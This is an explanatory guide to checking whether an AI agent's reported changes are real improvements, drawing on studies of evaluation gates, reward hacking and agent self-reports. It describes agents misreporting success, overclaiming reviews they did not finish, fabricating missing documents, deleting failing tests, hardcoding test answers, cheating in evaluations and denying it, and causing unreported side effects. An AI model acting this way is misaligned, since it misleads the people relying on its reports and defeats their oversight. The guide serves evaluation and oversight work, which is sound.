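# How to verify that an AI agent's changes are real improvements

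## What counts as a verified improvement

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Agents now edit code, web pages and prompts, and some rewrite their own instructions. Often nobody is watching as the agent makes a change, reports on it and starts on the next one. Verifying a change means finding out whether the new version is better than the one it replaces, using evidence other than the agent's own report.

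An agent that adds a quote from a named customer to a web service's sign-up page may report that conversions, the number of visitors who finish signing up, will rise. When Park and Choi (2026) let an agent make this edit in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, their simulated visitors produced six fewer sign-ups than before, even though testimonials are standard advice for such pages.

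### Five claims in one report

"Conversions will rise" sounds like a single claim, but anyone who acts on it is relying on five:

1. The change exists. The quote is in the page that the server sends out.
2. It works. Visitors can read the quote, and the form below it still goes through.
3. The new page scores better than the old one on some test.
4. The new page brings in more sign-ups from real visitors.
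5. Somebody else can get the same result.

A claim further down the list can fail while everything above it holds, and the five need different evidence.

The stored state of the system shows whether the change exists. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the agent's environment when it finishes). A flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For the sign-up page, the evidence is both the edited file in version control and the page that the live server delivers, because the two can differ, for instance when the agent edits a copy that nobody deploys.

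A person or program has to use the page to verify that it works. Finding the new account in the database after submitting the form is stronger evidence than seeing a thank-you message. Similarly, according to Anthropic's guide, the grader in WebArena, a set of browser tasks for testing agents, checks for the order itself, not just the confirmation page. Existing functions need testing too, because a change can work as intended and still break something else.

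A claim that scores improved needs both versions to be run on the same test, enough cases to make luck an unlikely explanation, and some knowledge of who wrote the test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite a program and its tests together. They found that the agents' own scores could stay near perfect while the program did badly in use. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the tests may share the program's mistaken assumption or cover only the easy cases.

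The target metric is the quantity that the change should improve, which here is sign-ups. Most tests instead measure a proxy, such as page speed or another language model's opinion of the text, because it is easier or quicker to get. A better proxy score doesn't establish whether sign-ups will change. The usual way to find out is an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns visitors to the old or new page and counts the sign-ups from each. According to Anthropic's guide, this takes days or weeks and requires enough traffic to reach a result. Even the sign-up count can be a proxy. At one point, the agent in Park and Choi's experiment removed the step in which users verify their email address. The count went up, but presumably so did the number of accounts whose owners can't be reached.

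Confirmation by someone else means that a second party repeats the comparison on its own data, and the gain it finds can be much smaller. A 2023 journal article reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised clicks by 55 percent, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three large commercial sites with more than 1.9 million users each. They estimated gains of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, none of which they could distinguish from zero.

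Not every change needs the whole list. If an agent repairs a crash, a test that used to fail and now passes may be enough, provided the other tests still pass. Park and Choi ran a second task whose instructions defined success as five features of the page, all visible in the files. Another language model, reading those files, accepted no useless changes. Verification becomes harder when a change's success depends on something outside the files, such as what visitors do.

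### How many promotions are false

Each iteration of a loop has to end with a decision, based on the evidence, about whether to adopt the agent's change. The version the agent proposes is the candidate, and the version in use is the incumbent. The gate is the method for choosing between them, such as a test suite, an A/B test, a person's judgment, or just the agent's claim that the candidate is better. Promotion means replacing the incumbent with the candidate.

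The definition of a real improvement that works best here comes from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It uses V(A) for the average score of a system A over all the cases it could meet in use, not just those in the test. The true gain is V(candidate) minus V(incumbent), and a change is a real improvement if that gain is positive. Promoting a candidate whose true gain is zero or less is a false promotion, and turning down one whose true gain is positive is a false rejection.

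Counting a gain of exactly zero as false is a choice, and papers handle it differently. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses "false commit" for a gain of zero or less and reserves "harmful commit" for an actual loss. Sun and colleagues also allow a threshold above zero, for when a tiny gain isn't worth having. If the target metric is sign-ups, a tidy-up of the page's code is a false promotion under any of these definitions. It may still be worth doing, but for a different target metric, such as how easily the next programmer can read the file.

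Three numbers determine how far to trust what comes through a gate:

- p, the share of proposals that are real improvements
- a, the share of the other proposals that the gate accepts anyway
- b, the share of the real improvements that the gate accepts

Of all proposals, a fraction (1 − p)a are useless or harmful and get through, and a fraction pb are real and get through. So the false share of promotions is

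(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pb)

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 proposals, and 30 are real improvements. The gate accepts 90 percent of those 30 and 40 percent of the other 70.

| | Real improvements | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 30 | 70 |
| Promotions | 27 | 28 |
| Rejections | 3 | 42 |

Of the 55 promotions, 28 (51 percent) are false, even though the gate promotes nine in ten real improvements and rejects most of the other changes. This happens because the 70 changes that aren't improvements outnumber the 30 that are.

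Nearly all of the reduction in the false share comes from rejecting more useless proposals. Cutting a from 40 to 10 percent brings the false share down to 21 percent, and getting it to 5 percent requires cutting a to about 2 percent. Missing fewer real improvements hardly helps, because with a still at 40 percent, a gate that let in all 30 would have a false share of 48 percent. In practice a stricter gate usually rejects more real improvements as well, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad promotion does.

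A gate that accepts everything has a = b = 1, which reduces the formula to 1 − p. In the example that is 70 percent, so the imperfect gate did achieve something. The result is also 1 − p whenever a equals b. A coin toss, for instance, promotes half as many candidates as accepting everything, but the same proportion of those promotions are false. Relying on the agent's own prediction amounts to accepting everything if the agent always predicts success. This happened in Park and Choi's experiment, where 56 percent of the proposals brought no gain, so 56 percent of that gate's promotions were false.

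This arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used it to show that where few of the relationships researchers test are real, most positive findings can be wrong even if each study follows the rules. Pauker (2005), in a reply titled *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, preferred to use odds, which are easier to calculate in one's head. The odds that a promotion is real are the odds before the gate, p to (1 − p), multiplied by b/a, which is all the gate contributes. In the example, that is 30 to 70 times 2.25, or 27 to 28.

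People regularly mistake a for the false share. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) quotes A/B testing software vendors and books that treat a 10 percent significance threshold as a 10 percent chance of being wrong, or make a similar mistake. The threshold limits how often a useless change passes. The share of passing changes that are useless also depends on p, which is low. The paper calculates the false share among statistically significant wins from success rates that organisations have published for their own experiments. In that calculation, a is 2.5 percent and b is what statisticians call power.

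| Where the tests ran | p | False share if b = 80% | False share if b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Kohavi and colleagues call the success rates ballpark figures because companies count successes differently. The rates are also for ideas that came from people, so an agent's p could be higher or lower, depending on the task and how much easy work is left.

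So p needs estimating case by case. If r is the share of all proposals that the gate accepts, then p = (r − a)/(b − a). In the example r is 55 percent, so p is 15/50, or 30 percent. One can estimate a and b by testing the gate. Submitting an unchanged copy of the incumbent many times as if it were a candidate gives a rough figure for a, at least for changes that do nothing. For b, one can plant a known improvement. When comparing gates, ZayxShawn gave an agent one harmful instruction whose removal was sure to help, then checked which gates accepted the removal.

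The evidence available to a gate also limits how well it can separate real improvements from other changes. Guo and colleagues prove this for gates that have only the information the agent has. Their proof concerns harmful and harmless changes, but the same argument applies here. The difference b − a, between the shares of real improvements and of other changes that the gate accepts, cannot exceed the largest difference in how often any observable sign, or combination of signs, appears in the two groups. Suppose the most telling sign in the agent's transcript appears with 60 percent of the real improvements and 40 percent of the other changes. Then b − a is at most 20 points, and a gate that accepts 90 percent of the real improvements must accept at least 70 percent of the rest. If p, the share of proposed changes that are real improvements, is 30 percent, at least 64 percent of the changes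 that gate promotes would be false improvements. A better analysis of the same transcript cannot raise the limit on b − a, but evidence from outside the transcript can.

### Why the measure and the goal come apart

So far we have treated a and b as fixed properties of the gate, but they tend to get worse with use. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people or programs start aiming at it. In machine learning this is called reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as optimisation that raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. A proxy usually tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but hard optimisation leads to unusual ones, where nobody has checked that it still does. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a clear example from training a legal reasoning model with a proxy reward for surface features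 of its answers. Over roughly 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the earlier literature as finding that the gap between the proxy and the true objective grows with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimiser's intent.

A loop creates that pressure and also builds on its own mistakes, because each promoted candidate becomes the next starting point. If a false promotion makes the page worse, on average, by as much as a real one improves it, the 55 promotions in the example leave the page slightly worse than it started, even though all 55 were logged as improvements. A later candidate that only undoes some of the damage then counts as a real improvement, because it is compared with the incumbent and not with the original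 page.

The share of proposed edits that are real improvements, p, is likely to fall during a run. Park and Choi describe a run in which the agent found the large gains first, such as cutting needless steps from the form, then kept making edits that sounded just as sensible but reduced sign-ups. If p drops from 30 to 10 percent and the gate doesn't change, the share of accepted edits that aren't real improvements rises from 51 to 80 percent.

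The gate may also become less reliable as the search continues. Most loops score every candidate on the same fixed test. Sun and colleagues point out that later candidates then depend on how earlier ones scored, so the search gradually fits the quirks of those test cases, and a useless change is more likely to pass in round 150 than in round 1. In their experiment, with 200 rounds per run, as many as 20.7 percent of a method's promotions were false.

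## Why an agent's report of success is weak evidence

An agent's report that a change worked is evidence only if the agent would have reported something else if the change had failed. Like any other gate, a claim of success multiplies the odds of success by b/a, where b is now how often the agent claims success after succeeding and a is how often it claims it after failing.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success after failing. It uses runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose grader compares the final database with the correct one. In the retail tasks, agents failed in 895 of 4,029 runs, so the estimated chance of success before reading any report is 78 percent. In 47 percent of the failures, or about 421 runs, the agent still told the customer at the end that the job was done. Advani calls this false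 success, which means claiming that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not.

Advani classified the closing messages of failed runs only. Suppose, generously, that all 3,134 successful runs ended in a claim of success too. The share of claims that are true is then

3,134 / (3,134 + 421) = 88%

So an agent's claim of success raises the probability that it succeeded from 78 to 88 percent, and about one claim in eight is false. Another 24 percent of the failures ended in messages that Advani's method couldn't classify. If customers would read those messages as claims of success too, the probability of success given a claim drops from 88 to 83 percent.

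That 88 percent is high mostly because the agents had a high success rate, which a loop may not have. Here b/a is 1/0.47, or about 2.1. In a loop where 30 percent of proposals are real improvements, a claim of success with the same b/a would raise the chance that a proposal is a real improvement only to 48 percent.

An agent's admission of failure is much stronger evidence than a claim of success. If successful runs always end in a claim of success, every admission of failure comes from a failed run. Reports are therefore worth reading for the failures they disclose, even when the claimed successes need checking by other means.

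### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

The tau2-bench part of Advani's study covers 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Advani labeled the 1,730 failures by searching each closing message for completion phrases, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for failure or handover phrases, such as "unable to process". Messages with only completion phrases counted as false successes, those with only failure or handover phrases as honest failures, and those with both or neither as ambiguous. A human reader checked 200 of the unambiguous labels and agreed with 91.5 percent.

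The last column below repeats the retail calculation for each type of task, with the same generous assumption.

| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | Chance of success | Chance of success after a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 78% | 89% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 78% | 88% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 89% | 99.6% |

False success may be so rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, while in the other tasks only the agent can. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because it rests on one set of tasks with 15 false successes, and telecom differs from the others in other ways too.

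The differences between models are also large. False successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. At the retail success rate, a claim of success would be right 96 percent of the time from GPT-5.2 and 82 percent of the time from the Qwen model. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in false successes, the model tended to argue in this reasoning that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

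Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the labels don't depend on wording, and automated tests check what changed. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" all 2,602 times that they recorded anything, so their reports give no information about whether a task succeeded.

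The other two designs sometimes recorded "fail", but 1,425 of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (76 percent) were marked "success". Advani's counts imply that these designs recorded "success" 2,014 times and were right in 589 cases, or 29 percent. That is only slightly above the 24 percent success rate across all their runs with a recorded status. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current agents will succeed more often on these tasks. But the figures show that a claim of success is weak evidence when success is rare and most failures are also recorded as successes. Failed runs were marked "success" more often on the easiest tasks (88 percent) than on the hardest (70 percent), so simple tasks need checking too.

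### Error, missing information and misrepresentation

A false report can come about in different ways, which call for different remedies. Take the agent that edits a sign-up page:

- **Honest error.** The agent tests the form, the test passes, and it reports that the form works. The test missed a fault. A better test would help.
- **Missing information.** The agent reports that sign-ups will rise, but it has no data from visitors. Only new evidence can settle the matter.
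- **Misrepresentation.** The agent reports that it tested the form, but its log contains no test. Comparing the report with the log exposes this.

Misrepresentation here means a mismatch between an agent's report and its own record, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Advani's comparison of claims with the database catches false reports whatever their cause, but usually doesn't show what the cause was.

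Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found many false reports of success that look like honest mistakes. The study gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. They completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time but 51 percent of those in chains, largely because later work rested on uncaught mistakes. Asking an agent to look again would not have helped much, since agents were right 53 percent of the time when they judged whether an implementation was correct. Telling an agent that a request had failed, and giving it one attempt at repair, raised completion of the chained requests to 59 percent.

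Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for misrepresentation directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, the researchers ask an agent to review between 100 and 519 files, such as the code of a payments service, and to state what the review covered. They then check the log of the agent's actions to see which files it opened. The standard is lenient, since a file counts as opened if the log shows even one line that appears in no other file.

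Across 1,140 runs by 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of reviews. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6 percent. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them.

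Even if every complete review claimed to be complete, only 47 percent of the reviews making that claim would be complete, compared with 32 percent of reviews overall. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, while reviews that opened every file missed 32 percent. Reviews that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their readers knew that there was more to check.

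A further experiment with six of the models shows that an agent's claim can become more reliable without the agent becoming more candid. Smyth and colleagues ran 600 reviews in which the agent had to work alone and 600 in which it had to give parts of the work to subagents, helper agents that it launches itself.

| | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reviews | 258 | 405 |
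| False claims of a complete review | 207 | 98 |
| Highest possible share of such claims that are true | 55% | 81% |
| Incomplete reviews that hid or didn't mention the gap | 81% | 94% |

With subagents, a claim of completeness was more likely to be true because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also don't infer intent, and some of their examples are hard to classify. When they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, the runs that approved it had restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if describing the expected proof. That looks like error, but the model also wrote in those reports that every step had a justification, though the faulty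 step had none.

Misrepresentation is easier to identify when something blocks the task and the agent's log records the obstacle. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models simple tasks with broken tools or missing files. When a task called for downloading a document that didn't exist, the agents invented the document in 45 percent of runs on average, then analysed it as if it were real. GPT-5 never did this. In one comparison, adding a dedicated tool for reporting failure cut the rate of invented documents from 62.5 to 27.5 percent.

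Asking an agent whether it broke any rules only produces another self-report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried this after tests in which models had to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system, under rules that limited how they could do it. Each of five models made 475 runs, and the share with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

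AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume the models meant to deceive, and notes that some may have misunderstood the rules, in which case their denials would be honest errors. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation when a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway. Either way, an agent's denial is not enough to show that its result is legitimate.

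### Why the published rates differ so much

Studies of ordinary work give much lower figures. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Some come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce, the research lab that ran the study. A language model searched them for overselling, meaning messages that would make a reasonable user think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence showed. It found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of agents weakening a check on their work without permission in 1.9 percent. In one session that Transluce published, an agent deleted a failing test, then reported that it had converted the integration tests.

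The table compares the main results. For retail, telecom and AppWorld, it counts claims of success after a failure. For OverclaimBench, it counts incomplete reviews that the agent presented as complete or delivered without mentioning the gaps.

| Study | Share of failed or incomplete runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench (Smyth and colleagues) | 80% | 55% |
| AppWorld, runs with a status from two designs (Advani) | 76% | 58% |
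| tau2-bench retail (Advani) | 47% | 10% |
| tau2-bench telecom (Advani) | 3% | 0.4% |
| SWE-chat, severe overselling only (Transluce) | not measured | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions, severe overselling only (Transluce) | not measured | 0.1% |

The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Advani's 47 percent for retail is a share of failures. As a share of all runs, it is 10 percent, which is the figure to compare with Transluce's 1.8 percent.

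Transluce and Advani also use different thresholds. Transluce classes a case as severe only if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it, which Transluce counted as overselling but not as severe. Transluce also excludes honest mistakes from the severe cases if the agent had some basis for its report. Advani counts every false claim, however small or innocent.

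Finally, the tasks differ. Smyth and colleagues designed theirs to be long and tedious, and Guo, Liu and colleagues made parts of theirs impossible, whereas ordinary sessions include plenty of work that an agent can do. The rate of severe overselling differed by a factor of 18 even between the two sets of real sessions, which used the same definition and the same judge. The users, projects and models differed, and Transluce's data isn't enough to tell which of these was responsible.

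Studies of real sessions also miss some false reports. If an agent breaks something and neither the agent nor the user notices, the transcript may contain no sign of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) began with reports in SWE-chat that the agents later admitted were wrong, which leaves out any errors that were never discovered. Overstated success was the most common problem in the admitted reports. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

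The useful figure for deciding whether to trust a claim of success is *a*, the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. It can't be calculated from Transluce's rates, because nobody knows how many of the sessions failed. A team can estimate *a* for its own agent by checking the outcomes of a random sample of runs and calculating what share of the failures the agent reported as successes.

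### Whether a second model can catch false reports

Many teams use a judge model, a second language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the work succeeded. Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five prompts. Some prompts included a checklist, and others left out some or all of what the agent had written.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Across all pairs of one false success and one true success, AUROC is the share in which the judge rates the false success as more likely to have failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

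The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

Advani argues that confident closing language misled the judges. Three of them gave higher failure scores to runs that ended with the agent admitting failure than to runs that ended with it claiming success, regardless of the actual outcome. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still scored between 0.48 and 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had written to the customer and left only the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the system's responses.

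Simple text classifiers did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. They learn from labelled examples which words and pairs of words tend to appear in false successes. Leaving out the closing message made little difference, lowering AUROC from 0.934 to 0.924 in an easier test where training and test runs could share tasks. This suggests that the classifiers hadn't just learned the closing phrases Advani used to label the runs.

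One of Advani's comparisons overstates the classifiers' advantage. If a team reviews the 10 percent of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier reportedly catches 72 percent of false successes and the best judge catches 13 percent. But the paper's precision figures imply that about 7 percent of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with about 45 percent of the judge's. At 45 percent, even a perfect judge could catch only 22 percent of false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of cases, so the fairer comparison is 0.83 for the classifier against 0.64 for the judge.

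Advani's AppWorld results for judges, where the best AUROC was 0.54, are harder to interpret. The test asked judges whether the agent had completed the task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The correct answer is "no" in both cases, so a judge that always answered correctly, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

Advani recommends the classifiers only for choosing which runs a person should look at. When they flagged 10 percent of runs, half of those flagged were false alarms. Moving the classifiers from airline to retail tasks, or the reverse, cut their AUROC to below 0.70, although 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought one classifier back up to 0.83. Confident wording can also fool them. When Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 admissions of failure as confident claims of success, the classifier's verdict changed in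 10 cases.

Judge models do much better when the evidence is in the text they are reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming-contest problems in a folder where cheating was easy. For instance, an agent could copy the expected answers from the test file into its program. The judge read the problem and the finished program, but not the agent's account of its work, and decided whether the program was a legitimate attempt. On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges when compared with human review, and GPT-5 made one false alarm.

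This is a success for judge models, but a short program with the answers written into it is understandably easy to recognise. What the judge reads may not show that the agent never made a database entry, or that sign-ups fell on the live site. Gabor and colleagues also tested the judges on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and their percentages imply that only four of these were on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed one case in five would still catch all four about 41 percent of the time. The researchers only spot-checked the programs that no automated check had flagged, so they may have missed some cheating.

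The judges in *EvilGenie* also assessed whether a program cheated, not whether it worked. On the same unambiguous problems, 35 percent of the programs from Anthropic's Claude Code were legitimate attempts that gave wrong answers. Correctly clearing those programs of cheating would not have revealed their errors, which someone would still have had to find by running them.

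## Checking the stored result and rerunning the tests

The quickest way to check an agent's report is to look at whatever the agent was supposed to change. Quick checks should come first, since a missing database record can show in seconds that the report is wrong. If the result looks right, the next step is to rebuild the candidate somewhere the agent has never worked and rerun the tests.

### Reading the state directly

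The person or program doing the check has to query the system directly rather than rely on output the agent pasted into its report, because the agent may have queried a test database or run the query before a later step undid the change. Park and Choi recommend a separate process that reads the database, version history and web analytics with its own tools. They also recommend append-only logs, which let a program add entries but not alter old ones. If an agent can overwrite a status field, the field may read "done" with no trace of what it held before. The advice about logs comes from watching a single deployment, and Park and Choi didn't test it separately.

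For code, the evidence is the difference between two commits, which are saved versions of the project. It lists every line the agent added or removed, except in files the agent created but never committed. A candidate that needs one of those files will work only on the agent's machine.

If the agent's log is complete and contains no write request, the agent can't have changed the database, so there is no need to inspect it. According to Advani, agents that falsely recorded success in AppWorld had typically read data without changing it. A write request in the log is weaker evidence, because the system may have refused it. Some systems queue a refund and record it minutes later, so a check that runs too early will reject a change that worked.

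### Comparing the state before, after and required

In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The database had no record of this. To check such a run, one needs the state before it, the state that the task requires and the state afterwards. The records might look like this:

| Record | Before | Required | After |
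|---|---|---|---|
| Flight on the reservation | Original flight | New flight | Original flight |
| Refunds | None | One, of $686, to the customer's card | None |
| The customer's other bookings | Two | The same two | The same two |

The state is the same before and after, so the agent changed nothing, whatever the conversation contains. Recording the earlier state matters because the refund might already have existed, in which case the final state would be correct but the agent would deserve no credit.

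The tau2-bench grader automates this comparison. It scores a run 1 if the system ends in the required state and 0 otherwise, so the refund case scores 0. AppWorld instead runs several small tests on each task's final data, so different ways of completing the task can pass. The tests also check for changes the task didn't require. For a refund, one test might check the amount, another the card, and another that no other payment changed.

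An exact comparison with one expected state can reject good work. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found some tasks whose expected state left out a legitimate way to help the customer. In those tasks the database comparison penalised any change to the data, while a separate check on the agent's messages accepted the alternative. They also found runs that passed only because the simulated customer confirmed a mistaken action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. Such cases were few, but they are a reason to write the required state as a list of conditions and to have a person read some of the failures.

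It also helps to run the check before the agent has done anything. If the check already passes, it can't show that the agent did the task.

### Looking for side effects

A side effect is a change that nobody asked for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. An agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The run would have passed a check that only measured free space.

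The comparison has to cover more than the records the task mentions. In a database, that can mean comparing row counts and checksums (short codes that change when the data changes) for every table. In a project folder, it means listing every changed file, including settings, permissions and scheduled jobs. Emails and payments must be checked separately because they leave the system and may appear only in the logs of the service that sent them.

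On a live system, this comparison will also pick up other people's changes. Running the agent on a copy that nobody else uses avoids this. Giving the agent its own account also helps, because the system's log then shows which changes it made.

### Rebuilding from a clean copy

An agent's workspace fills up with things that the live system won't have, such as packages it installed by hand, cached results and leftover test data. A candidate may depend on any of them without the agent noticing. The remedy is to build it again from nothing:

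1. Start a fresh machine or container, set up like the live system.
2. Fetch the candidate's commit from version control. Don't copy the agent's folder.
3. Install only the packages that the project lists, in the listed versions.
4. Load a known copy of the database.
5. Replace the test files with the incumbent's, along with any settings that control which tests run.
6. Run all the tests, and record how many passed, failed, were absent or didn't run.
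7. Do the same for the incumbent.

Building the incumbent as well as the candidate helps show whether a failure comes from the candidate or the setup. If both fail to build, the cause may be a missing password or a package server that is down. A test that fails on both versions isn't evidence that the agent broke something.

The original tests matter because an agent that can edit tests can raise the pass rate without changing the program. Suppose the current version passes 196 of 200 tests, and the agent deletes the four that fail. The pass rate rises from 98 to 100 percent, but the program is no better. Recording the number of tests, and preferably their names, makes the deletion visible.

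Some edits to tests are legitimate. If the task was to make the phone number on a sign-up form optional, an old test that expects an error when the number is missing should now fail. Running the original tests reveals each such case as a failure, so a person can decide whether the new behaviour is intended. The agent's new tests are worth running too, as long as they don't replace the old ones.

### Adding tests that the agent has not seen

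Even when you rerun the original tests on a clean build, the agent could usually read those tests while it worked. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by having coding agents write 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents had a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined several features. The specification already required these combinations to work, and a reference solution passed both sets of tests.

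The agents came close to full marks on the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's programs scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the loop chose which version to build on.

This gap tends to grow with the length of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's lines of code. The abstract gives 28 points and omits that the figure describes the worst runs. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, but the worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

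Sparse testing is a likely reason. The short tasks had 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, but the long programs were about nine times as long, so the number of tests per thousand lines fell from roughly ten to one. The long programs presumably also had more ways for features to interact.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but most of the failures they classified were not deliberate exploits. In one database program, each type of query worked alone, but combined queries failed because the parts of the program didn't share information about columns. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. An agent could write such a program while trying to do the task properly.

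One program was plainly an exploit. The agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" looked up each answer, scoring 97 percent on the visible tests and 0 percent on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53 percent and 43 percent, respectively. The loop kept the table because its visible score was higher, which counts here as a false promotion.

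Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one database task, grew by 25 points for the compiler task, and hardly changed for several others. They suggest that extra tests help when the agent can do the work but lacks feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

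Hidden tests should also include input that the program ought to refuse, such as a malformed email address in a sign-up form. Zhao and colleagues tested a separate compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83 percent of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all of the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, which the standard suite didn't cover.

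The hidden score is more informative than the gap, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Running new hidden tests on a version known to be good also helps, because otherwise a faulty test will look like a fault in the candidate. Keeping the tests hidden over many rounds takes further precautions, since every score the agent sees reveals some information about them.

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, is closer to the loops that improve an existing system. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible measure was the speed of the small program alone, while the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. In 74 percent of the optimisations, the visible measure improved but training got no faster, or failed. The gap between success on the visible and hidden measures widened from 26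 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

In the same study, agents reviewed their own history for signs of gaming the measure whenever the visible score reached a new high. This lowered the share of gains that appeared only in the visible score from 79 to 59 percent on the graphics-chip tasks, but the share rose from 44 to 65 percent on a set of algorithm problems, so self-review can't replace the hidden measure.

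### Correct results reached the wrong way

A run can also pass because the agent broke a rule or found the answer without doing the work. Tests of the final state will miss this, since the final state is correct. (They will also miss clumsy code, so a patch can pass every test and still be one that maintainers would refuse.)

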